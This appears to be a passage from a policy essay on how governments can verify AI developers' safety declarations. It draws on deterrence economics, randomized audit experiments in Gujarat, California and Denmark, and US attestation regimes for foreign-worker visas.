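However, an audit too weak to reassure anyone can still deter false declarations. With a 30 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a $100 million sanction makes the expected penalty $25 million higher for a company that lies than for one that tells the truth, which exceeds the $20 million gain from lying. If companies knew this and responded to it, far fewer than 100 of the declarations would be deliberately false. A clean result would then be reassuring mainly because of the sanction. The sanction deters only companies that know whether their declarations are false and can pay it.

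### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. In Shavell's (1986) *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and spend too little on making it safe.

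A developer cannot pay more than it is worth, which limits F in the deterrence condition. If a developer is worth $100 million and would gain $20 million from a false declaration, p must exceed 20 per cent, however large the legal fine. Exclusion can take away future revenue as well as present assets, but a company that expects to fail anyway has little future revenue to lose.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe when a company must pay only for harm it causes through carelessness than when it must pay for any harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $500 million could cause a $10 billion accident, and a $22 million precaution would cut the chance of it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $400 million of expected harm. If the developer must pay for any accident, the precaution saves it only $20 million (4 per cent of $500 million),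 so it doesn't take the precaution. If it must pay only when it has skipped the precaution, taking the precaution removes the whole 5 per cent risk of losing $500 million. That saves it $25 million, so it takes the precaution. A duty to follow a safety framework resembles this carelessness rule, provided that somebody can check whether the company followed the framework.

Insurance could make more money available to victims. But in Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys none, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay itself. Insurance may also make a company less careful if insurers can't see how careful it is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, and suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. A pandemic could cost far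 more.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm and safety rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether anyone would sue, and administrative costs. For frontier AI, these conflict. Developers know more than regulators, which favours lawsuits. But developers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of a pathogen might never learn that a model had helped someone make it, which favours rules. Shavell thought activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. His formal analysis, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that combining lawsuits and rules is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and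 injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

### Whether anyone will check

So far p has been a fixed number. In practice the auditor has to decide whether an audit is worth the money, which depends on how much dishonesty they expect to find. If every company tells the truth, audits are a waste and the auditor stops doing them. Companies then gain by lying, so auditing becomes worthwhile again. Economists model the two decisions together as an inspection game. In the usual equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough to make lying no better than honesty, and companies lie just often enough to make audits worth their cost.

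Suppose an audit costs a regulator $2 million and detects half of all false declarations, and the regulator values each detection at $40 million. An audit breaks even when 10 per cent of declarations are false, because 10 per cent of 50 per cent of $40 million is $2 million. In equilibrium, therefore, 10 per cent of declarations are false. If a developer gains $20 million from a false declaration and faces a $200 million sanction when it is detected, the regulator audits 20 per cent of the time, because 20 per cent of 50 per cent of $200 million is $20 million.

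If the sanction doubles to $400 million, the regulator can deter companies equally well by auditing 10 per cent of the time, so it audits less, and one declaration in ten is still false. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its own model of an AI system and an AI auditor. In laboratory experiments that it cites, higher penalties did reduce inspections, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts, so a larger sanction may reduce false declarations in practice.

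In this model, audits that are better at detecting false declarations make them less common. If an audit detected only one in ten of the false declarations it examined, the regulator would not check until half of all declarations were false, and raising the sanction further would not change that. If it detected nine in ten, the share of false declarations would fall to less than 6 per cent.

A government can escape the paradox by committing to audits in advance. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) shows that the commitment must be enforceable, because a regulator that expects truthful reports has no reason to pay for checking them. Its result also requires fines that the regulator can collect and a technology that can verify the reports. The yearly audit in Illinois is such a commitment, because the law requires it even if every previous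 audit was clean. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model doesn't commit it to audits, because the Commission decides when to use that power.

Several models from 2026 apply these ideas to particular AI declarations. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) deals with companies that must remove someone's data from a trained model. The auditor chooses how intensively to check, the company chooses how thoroughly to delete, and neither sees the other's choice. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and must also delete the data properly, which makes its model worse.

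*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers an operator that declares one model and runs another. It derives the smallest penalty that makes an honest declaration the operator's best choice, given the chance that the model's behaviour reveals the swap. It assumes that honest operators never trigger an alarm. A developer that tests one version and releases another does something similar, but the two versions might behave so alike that the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough.

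*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against people who misreport strategically, but it leaves noisy or partial verification for future work. This is a serious gap for AI models, because hard-to-observe failures are mostly a problem of noisy and partial verification.

### Why firms comply when fines are rare

Many environmental rules have worked better than the basic condition would predict. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply a significant portion of the time. This is called the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

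In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups, and it inspects one group more often and fines it more severely. The regulator can move a firm into the stricter group if inspectors find a violation, and back to the lenient group if they later find that it complies.

Suppose a regulator sorts firms into a strict group and a lenient group, and compliance costs a firm $8 million a year. In the strict group, inspectors come every second year on average and fine violators $10 million, so the expected fine is $5 million a year. That is less than the cost of compliance, but a firm that passes an inspection returns to the lenient group, where inspectors come once in ten years on average and move violators back to the strict group without fining them. A firm that always violates ends up stuck in the strict group, paying an average of $5 million a year. A firm that complies in the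 strict group and violates in the lenient one spends about two years in the strict group for every ten in the lenient one. It complies about one year in six, never pays a fine, and spends an average of about $1.3 million a year.

That is better than never complying, but it would be a poor result for biological-weapon safeguards. It also depends on inspections that find violations. Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs, and don't necessarily hold without it. Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory and found that participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts.

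*Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. This could happen with AI too, because a regulator would deal with the same few developers year after year. An agency might overlook a late report from a company that gives the agency's testers good access. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sensible bargain from weak enforcement.

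### Lower penalties for owning up

A regulator can also learn of a violation from the violator. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, so a violator expects to pay $100. If violators who report themselves are fined $99, they will report, and the expected fine for breaking the rule barely falls. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this saves the cost of finding those who report. It also replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one, which is better for people who dislike risk. Early reports may also limit the harm, for instance if a developer can still withdraw a model.

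An AI developer will confess to a failure only if the reduced penalty for confessing is lower than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If it faces a $200 million sanction and a 10 per cent chance of detection, it will confess if the reduced penalty is just under $20 million. If it faces a $1 million fine and a 1 per cent chance, the reduced penalty must be below $10,000. For failures that are very hard to observe, the reduced penalty must be close to zero, and the threat of the full penalty deters almost nobody. Self-reporting makes a working system of audits cheaper, but it can't replace one.

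A company can report only what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell mention that companies may avoid monitoring their own staff if discovering and reporting a violation would make them liable for it, a possibility the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen emphasised in 1994.

### What the condition leaves out

*Honest error.* The basic condition assumes the company knows its declaration is false, but often it will only suspect that its safeguards are weak. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are, a proper test would cost $3 million, and fixing a weakness would cost $20 million. If it tests and fixes any weakness it finds, it expects to spend $5 million. If it signs without testing, it risks the sanction only in the 10 per cent of cases where the statement is false. Testing is therefore cheaper only if the expected sanction for a false statement, p × F, exceeds $50 million.

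A sanction large enough to stop a company from deliberately lying about a $20 million weakness can thus be too small to make it look for weaknesses. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the sanction would have to exceed $200 million to stop the lie and $500 million to make the company look. If SB 53's good-faith exemption excused untested beliefs, the sanction would give it no incentive to look.

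*Staff.* Some employees will know that a test didn't take place, and some of them may report it. Suppose 20 people know, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them does so is about a third. Together with an audit that finds one breach in ten, this raises p from 10 to about 40 per cent, and the sanction needed to outweigh a $20 million gain falls from $200 million to about $50 million. Loyalty or fear could make the real chance of a report much smaller, and employees can't report a weakness that none of them has noticed.

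Staff may also have their own reasons to deceive the company. Polinsky and Shavell note that an employer can't always control employees by threatening their pay or their jobs, because an employee has limited money to lose. Personal criminal liability can then be useful even if the company could pay the whole fine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a reputational loss, L, to the fine, F, so a company complies when compliance costs less than p × (F + L). For a well-known developer, L could be much larger than a $1 million fine. But like the fine, this loss depends on detection, because customers can punish only what they find out about.

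Developers may also invest in safety because customers will pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs of its unsafe behaviour, so the developer can charge them more for a safer model. Audits and fines raise safety investment further, but they also reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. The market incentive probably works well for errors that businesses notice every day. It would do little to encourage safeguards against biological weapons, because a business that uses a model for customer service loses nothing if the same model helps a terrorist.

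Rules can even weaken such incentives. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Without regulation, the first company chooses some level of safety for its own commercial reasons. If the government sets a minimum below that level, the first company may lower its safety to the minimum.

*Irreversible harm.* The deterrence condition compares averages, so it can hold even when many attempts to cheat would succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to limit AI development but might secretly push ahead. For the country that is behind, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperation. Yet if it cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged the odds, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut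 that figure to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to make findings almost eight times as often.

A 4 per cent chance of losing $500 million might deter a rational developer from making a false declaration worth $20 million. But if the developer miscalculates, or a manager hides the problem, the breach still has a 96 per cent chance of going undetected. A government can accept that risk for fraudulent expense claims, but a later fine can't undo the harm if a released model helps someone build a biological weapon.

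## Randomised experiments on audits and self-reports

The deterrence condition assumes that companies respond to the chance of being caught. Researchers can test this by choosing at random which firms face stricter checks. Random selection makes the two groups similar in other respects, so any large difference that appears later probably comes from the checks. Economists have run such experiments on polluting factories, dangerous workplaces and taxpayers. Psychologists have also tested whether the way people sign a form makes them more honest when nobody checks.

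### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

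The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and factories that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average price was about 24,000 rupees, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

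To find the true pollution levels, the researchers paid engineering colleges to make unannounced visits, called backchecks, soon after the auditors' visits and measure the same pollutants in the same places. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. An auditor protecting a client has good reason to report a number just under the limit, because a very low reading might look suspicious and a high one might bring a penalty.

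The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
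3. Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The table shows what this meant for anyone relying on the reports, using the study's estimates for all pollutants combined. It assumes that the backchecks were accurate and that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

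| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were really over the limit | 44% | 38% |
| Readings that auditors reported as over the limit | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Share of "compliant" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

Under the old audits, the regulator had little reason to believe a clean report, and it reviewed most reports only cursorily. Under the new system, about one in twelve clean reports was wrong.

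Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, describes this as a 28 per cent reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

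The reason seems to be that the regulator saved its severe penalties for the worst polluters. When it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. A moderately dirty plant was therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly, and the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants.

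In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or another utility at least once under these penalties, so an honest audit report could lead to something close to temporary exclusion.

About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, under either system. Some weren't eligible and some had closed, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants in the comparison group avoided the audit on purpose. If so, audits that firms can avoid will tend to miss the firms that most need them. This could happen with California's voluntary AI audits.

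### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they tested them as one package. There were too few plants to test each part in a separate group, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory. If colleges did backchecks but factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

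There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after a year of decline. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent backcheck there, apparently because they realised that it could happen again.

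The experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment or of payment from a central pool. This matters for AI policy because Illinois's audit law bans fees that depend on the result but lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's old system also had formal safeguards but let clients hire their auditors, and those safeguards failed. But the experiment doesn't show that changing who hires the auditor would be enough without backchecks.

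The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They warned that the effects might weaken over time, for instance if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted parts of the reform anyway. The regulator agreed to assign auditors at random and pay them a fee set in advance, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. According to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither audit firms nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

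### Why doubling inspections changed so little

A regulator could also skip the auditors and send its own inspectors more often. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at the same time, in an experiment on 960 plants described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). A lottery chose which plants would get extra inspections, and the inspection rate at those plants roughly doubled.

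Average pollution fell only slightly. Some plants that would have been just over the limit moved to just under it, and most others carried on as before. Most plants had installed the filters and other devices that the regulator demanded, and the devices worked when used, so a lack of equipment does not explain why pollution fell so little.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains the weak result. The extra inspections found many more plants above the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit. The regulator mostly penalised these extreme polluters, and it was already visiting them often. An average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day.

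The experiment doubled the chance of a check, but the expected penalty stayed close to zero for most plants because findings had no consequences. An AI regulator that audited developers twice as often but never fined anyone for what it found should expect similar results.

The regulator inspected about half of the plants less than once a year, but it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because it comes from a model of how plants and the regulator behave, which the researchers fitted to the experiment.

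Random audits may still be useful. Targeting works when a regulator has some idea of where the problems are. In Gujarat, officials could use a plant's earlier readings, type and size as clues. Officials might have no such clues to weak safeguards against biological weapons, and a developer that knew which clues attracted audits could avoid producing them. A state with only a handful of frontier developers could also audit all of them every year, as Illinois plans to, and use its discretion to choose which claims to examine closely.

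Even good targeting left the regulator poorly informed, because it estimated a plant's annual pollution from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each. Continuous monitors that send readings straight to the regulator avoid this problem. In Surat, one of the two cities in the auditor study, researchers later ran an experiment on factories that were already installing such monitors. A lottery put half of them into a market where plants trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that those plants cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent relative to the rest. Both groups were getting monitors, so monitors alone can't explain the difference. The market added a cost for each extra unit of pollution, which is much more predictable than a rare order to close.

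### Random inspections in California

Random inspections had clearer benefits in Californian workplaces. The state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The economist David Levine told a committee of the US House of Representatives that when he learned of this, he saw an opportunity to settle a decades-long debate (Levine, 2012).

According to HealthDay, three researchers compared 409 workplaces that had received a random inspection with 409 that were eligible but had not received one. They used workers' compensation data to compare how injuries changed over time in the two groups.

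*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise. Converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival.

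This is good evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, but it doesn't show why. The manager may have feared a fine at the next visit, or the inspector may have helped a firm that was already willing to comply by pointing out a hazard the manager hadn't noticed. Both effects would be useful in AI.

The study also can't show how well the threat of an inspection works, because both groups faced the same threat beforehand. If that threat had already made every dangerous workplace in California safer, the comparison would not have measured the improvement. The 9.4 per cent is the extra effect of being inspected.

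California's results may differ from Gujarat's because a safety inspector can tell a firm to fix an ordinary hazard, such as a machine without a guard, and the firm can usually do so cheaply. Gujarat's regulator did little about ordinary violations. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two studies also measured different things in very different economies.

### Danish taxpayers and income that nobody else reports

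*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Denmark that directly tested the threat of an audit. The researchers worked with the country's tax authority on a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by NBER, an American economics research organisation.

In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited about half of the sample without warning and did not audit the rest. The audits found that taxpayers hid between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of income that employers, banks and others also reported, depending on the type, and about 42 per cent of income that only the taxpayer reported. The 42 per cent figure is fairly close to the American misreporting rate for similar income.

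Danes nevertheless evade little tax overall, because third parties report most of their income. The researchers attributed this more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

The next year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly selected employees before they completed their returns. Some letters said that the authority would certainly audit the recipient, and others said that it would audit half of the people who received the same letter. A comparison group received no letter. Recipients reported more of the income that only they could report, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than a 50 per cent chance of one. Taxpayers audited the year before also reported more. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed the reporting of income that others also reported, where there was little to correct.

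The letters come closest in these experiments to testing deterrence directly, because taxpayers changed their declarations before anyone had checked them. They responded to p, the chance of detection, much as the theory predicts. But the Danish authority could credibly threaten to audit, and people knew that an audit might well find what they had hidden. The same may not be true of audits of biological-weapon safeguards.

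Employer reporting of wages was not randomly assigned, so part of the gap between 42 per cent and less than 1 per cent may arise because people who want to hide income choose work that leaves fewer records. Still, the gap is so large that this seems unlikely to explain most of it.

The 42 per cent may also be too low, because it includes only the evasion that auditors detected. An undeclared cash payment that left no record would look the same as honest reporting. Any count of breaches that auditors find in AI declarations would have the same problem.

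The Danish results strengthen the case for finding someone other than the AI developer who can report the same facts. For example, a cloud company might be able to confirm that a developer ran a large computation on a certain date, which could help expose a skipped test, but it couldn't confirm that the safeguards work.

### Does signing make people honest?

Attestation would be more attractive if signing a declaration made people more truthful even when nobody checked it. For several years, evidence seemed to show that a signature could do this if it came at the right point on the form.

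Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own earnings. According to the paper, 37 per cent of those who signed first cheated, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the end. In a field experiment, about 13,000 customers of an American car insurer reported their mileage, which they had a reason to understate because higher mileage usually means a higher premium. Those who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more.

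The idea appealed to governments and companies because moving a signature costs almost nothing. But in 2020 the original researchers and two others reported no benefit from signing first, either in five new experiments or in a much larger repeat of the first laboratory experiment, with more than 1,200 participants. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileage before the experiment began, which proper random assignment would have made unlikely.

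In August 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioural scientists, showed that the insurance data were almost certainly fabricated. Customers' supposed mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real mileages would cluster around typical values and tail off gradually. Many records also seemed to be copies of others with small random changes. The journal retracted the paper the next month. In 2023 the bloggers presented evidence that somebody had altered data from the first laboratory experiment too.

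The failed replications are a stronger reason to abandon the claim than the fake data, which don't prove that an effect is absent. Most of these experiments compared two places for a signature, so they are weaker evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. The Danish results are more helpful on that question, because the same declaration covered wages and self-reported income, yet taxpayers hid a large share of their self-reported income.

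A signature may still be useful because it identifies a person who takes responsibility and can make it easier to prove that a false statement was deliberate. Both benefits work only through the threat of punishment.

### What the experiments cannot show for frontier AI

The table compares the experiments with the declarations of frontier developers. The last row uses SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

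| Setting | Size | How the researchers learned the truth | Harm from a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors, Gujarat | 473 plants | A second measurement at the same place | Dirtier air and water nearby |
| Inspections, Gujarat | 960 plants | Pollution readings | Dirtier air and water nearby |
| Inspections, California | 818 workplaces | Injury claims | Injuries or deaths at one workplace |
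| Tax audits, Denmark | 42,784 taxpayers | Thorough audits | Lost revenue |
| Frontier AI declarations | Perhaps a dozen companies | No agreed method | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |

The Gujarat experiment worked because an engineering college could measure the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's. No instrument gives a similar reading for a model's safeguards. If a second team repeated the auditor's tests and missed the same weaknesses, the results would agree, and an incentive scheme like Gujarat's would reward the auditor as if the report were accurate.

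The other half of the biological-weapon declaration, that the company followed its own framework, is more like the Gujarat case. A second examiner could read the same logs, interview the same staff and catch an auditor who had signed a report without doing the work. I therefore expect the lessons about auditors' incentives to apply better to claims about a company's conduct than to claims about what a model will do.

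An experiment on twelve developers would provide very little evidence. Suppose a lottery assigned six of them to strict audits and six to no audits, and four of the twelve turned out to have made false declarations. Even if all four were in the group without audits, this would be weak evidence that audits work, because a lottery would put all four in the same group by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

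A government could get more data by choosing at random which of a developer's models or claims to examine closely. But a developer that learned of one close examination might become more careful about all its declarations, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done after a backcheck at a plant under the old system. That would be good for safety but would make the effect of the audits harder to measure.

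There may also be too few competent AI auditors for random assignment to make much difference. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study in the first year, and they could do the job with standard equipment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. It would probably be expensive in AI too, but a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

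Company size also matters for penalties. The Gujarat plants each had reported capital investment of less than about $2 million, and losing electricity could stop production. A government can't infer from their response to stricter audits how a developer with billions in revenue would respond to the threat of a $1 million fine.

The experiments measured averages, and by that standard Gujarat's new system was a great success. But about 5 in every 100 readings were still falsely reported as compliant. That could be too many for biological-weapon safeguards, where a single failure might lead to an epidemic.

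A disaster would be unlikely to happen during a two-year experiment, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as skipped tests or weaknesses that auditors found, and assume that fewer of these meant a lower risk of disaster. A government would also find it hard to justify leaving a comparison group of dangerous models unchecked just to get a clean result.

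## Industries that moved between attestation, audit and pre-approval

Changes to how a government checks a whole industry involve real penalties and often many more firms than an experiment, but governments don't randomly assign firms to different rules. Four American cases resemble the choice of how to enforce AI developers' declarations: the checks on employers who hire foreign workers, companies that vouch for their own accounting controls, defence contractors that score their own cybersecurity, and makers of food ingredients.

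### Employers who hire foreign workers

Before hiring a foreign worker, many American employers must show the Department of Labor that no suitable American is available and that the hire won't push down local wages. They advertise the job at the going rate and consider everyone who applies. Separate programmes cover permanent jobs, seasonal farm work (the H-2A visa) and other seasonal work, such as landscaping and hotel jobs (the H-2B visa).

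Officials used to supervise this search. The department moved the permanent programme to attestation in 2005, and the two seasonal programmes followed in January 2009. Employers then ran the search themselves and signed a statement that they had followed the rules. Officials audited some employers afterwards, and could fine violators or debar them from the programme.

The reasons for the change were similar to those raised in the AI debate. H-2B applications rose by about 30 per cent in fiscal year 2007 and kept climbing, money was short, and employers complained of a slow and cumbersome process, according to the Department of Labor's *Temporary Non-Agricultural Employment of H-2B Aliens in the United States* (2011). The new rule also made punishment more likely by giving the department specific power to enforce H-2B promises, which it had lacked. For farm work, the Department of Labor (2008)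 combined attestation with "more rigorous penalties". As under California's SB 53, officials checked less beforehand and relied on the threat of a penalty later.

In March 2011 the department proposed to end attestation for H-2B, citing its audit results as a reason. In the first round of audits, which used a mostly random sample, 52 per cent of the employers that had attested to compliance had not complied. Compliance was higher in the second round, but only 55 per cent over both rounds. Some employers had offered less work than they promised or paid less than the required wage. Others had rejected American applicants for lacking a commercial driving licence that the job didn't require. Many never answered the auditors, and some audit letters came back in the post, which suggested that those companies didn't exist.

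Nearly half of these employers' statements were false in some respect, even though the employers knew when they signed that they could be audited, fined and debarred.

It is much less clear how serious the breaches were. Employers' groups objected that the department hadn't disclosed how many cases it audited and had counted trivial and serious violations alike. In the final version of *Temporary Non-Agricultural Employment of H-2B Aliens in the United States* (2012), the department replied that the audits revealed a pattern of non-compliance, regardless of how serious each breach was. This doesn't answer the objection, because an employer that made a small mistake in an advertisement and one that invented a job would each count as one failure.

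The department also gave no compliance rate for the years before attestation, as the Cato Institute's *Obama Admin Claimed More Bureaucracy Would Stop H-2B Violations. It Was Wrong* points out. The audits therefore can't show whether attestation made employers less honest or whether employers had always behaved this way.

A comparison with the later regime is not much better. Litigation kept the 2012 rule from taking effect, and officials returned to prior certification, a form of pre-approval, only in April 2015. *H-2B Visas*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, covers 503 audits that the department completed in fiscal year 2018. Only 35 per cent of the employers had fully complied. The Cato Institute, which favours lighter regulation, concluded that compliance had fallen by 20 percentage points since officials resumed checking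 evidence in advance, and blamed the programme's roughly 170 separate rules.

That conclusion is too strong. Of the 503 audits, 307 ended in a warning letter, in some cases because the employer hadn't reported that workers had left early. Only 17 led to anything more serious, three of them to debarment. Nobody has published the same breakdown for the audits of 2009 and 2010, so serious violations could have become rarer while minor ones became more common. Employers also faced no risk of these audits between December 2015 and May 2017, when Congress barred the department from auditing H-2B employers.

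The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, separately checked employers while attestation was still in force. Its *Management of H-2B Program Needs to Be Strengthened* (2012) reports that 27 of 33 employers could not support what they had attested.

| Who checked H-2B employers | Regime | Employers checked | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department, first round | Attestation | Not disclosed | 52% |
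| Labor Department, both rounds | Attestation | Not disclosed | 45% |
| Inspector General, 2012 | Attestation | 33 | 82% |
| Labor Department, fiscal year 2018 | Prior certification | 503 | 64% |

Under attestation, the two checkers' results differ by 37 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the regimes. Some of this gap may be chance, because 33 employers is a small sample, and some may arise because an employer with poor records can still have followed the rules. But the Inspector General's staff also checked more thoroughly, visiting 31 of the 33 employers, while the department's own auditors often didn't ask for the source documents. To learn whether a new law had made AI developers more honest, a state would have to use equally thorough checks before and after, or it might only measure a change in how thoroughly auditors checked.

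The department's audits also came late. Most took place six months after the jobs had ended, when a rejected American applicant could no longer benefit. The Inspector General recommended starting them within 120 days of the job's start. An audit of an AI model would also come too late if the developer had already replaced the model.

Farm work went back to prior certification sooner, after only 14 months of attestation, when the Department of Labor's *Temporary Agricultural Employment of H-2A Aliens in the United States* (2010) took effect in March 2010. The evidence for this change was thinner, and the department's 2009 proposal, of the same title, described it as "anecdotal". Some employers had held interviews at remote places that applicants had to pay to reach, or listed telephone numbers that didn't work. Some labour contractors had attested to licences they didn't have.

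Unemployment was also rising, and a new administration wanted to review its predecessor's policy. The 2008 rule had changed the formula for farm workers' minimum pay, which substantially cut wages in several job categories. The department gave the lower wages as a separate reason for a new rule, so the return to prior certification is weak evidence that attestation itself had failed.

### What prior certification could and couldn't check

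Prior certification let officials get mistakes corrected before they did harm. The department argued in 2012 that for many of the failures its audits had found, officials would have sent a notice and allowed the application to be fixed if they had seen the problem in time. Under attestation, officials learned of such failures only afterwards, if at all, when their main remedy was punishment.

The extra paperwork apparently cost employers little. The department estimated that ending attestation, together with two minor requirements about posters and job notices, would cost all H-2B employers combined about $14,000 a year. That figure evidently leaves out any losses from waiting for a decision, and delays matter a great deal to employers such as landscapers in spring.

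It isn't clear how much delay prior certification caused. According to the Cato Institute, 38 and 29 per cent of applications missed the department's 60-day target in the two years before attestation. This rose to 67 per cent in the first year of attestation, but by 2012 the department handled every application on time. Delays grew again after 2016, under prior certification, but demand had also jumped by then. GAO reports that on 1 January 2018 alone employers applied for about 81,000 workers, far more than the visas available.

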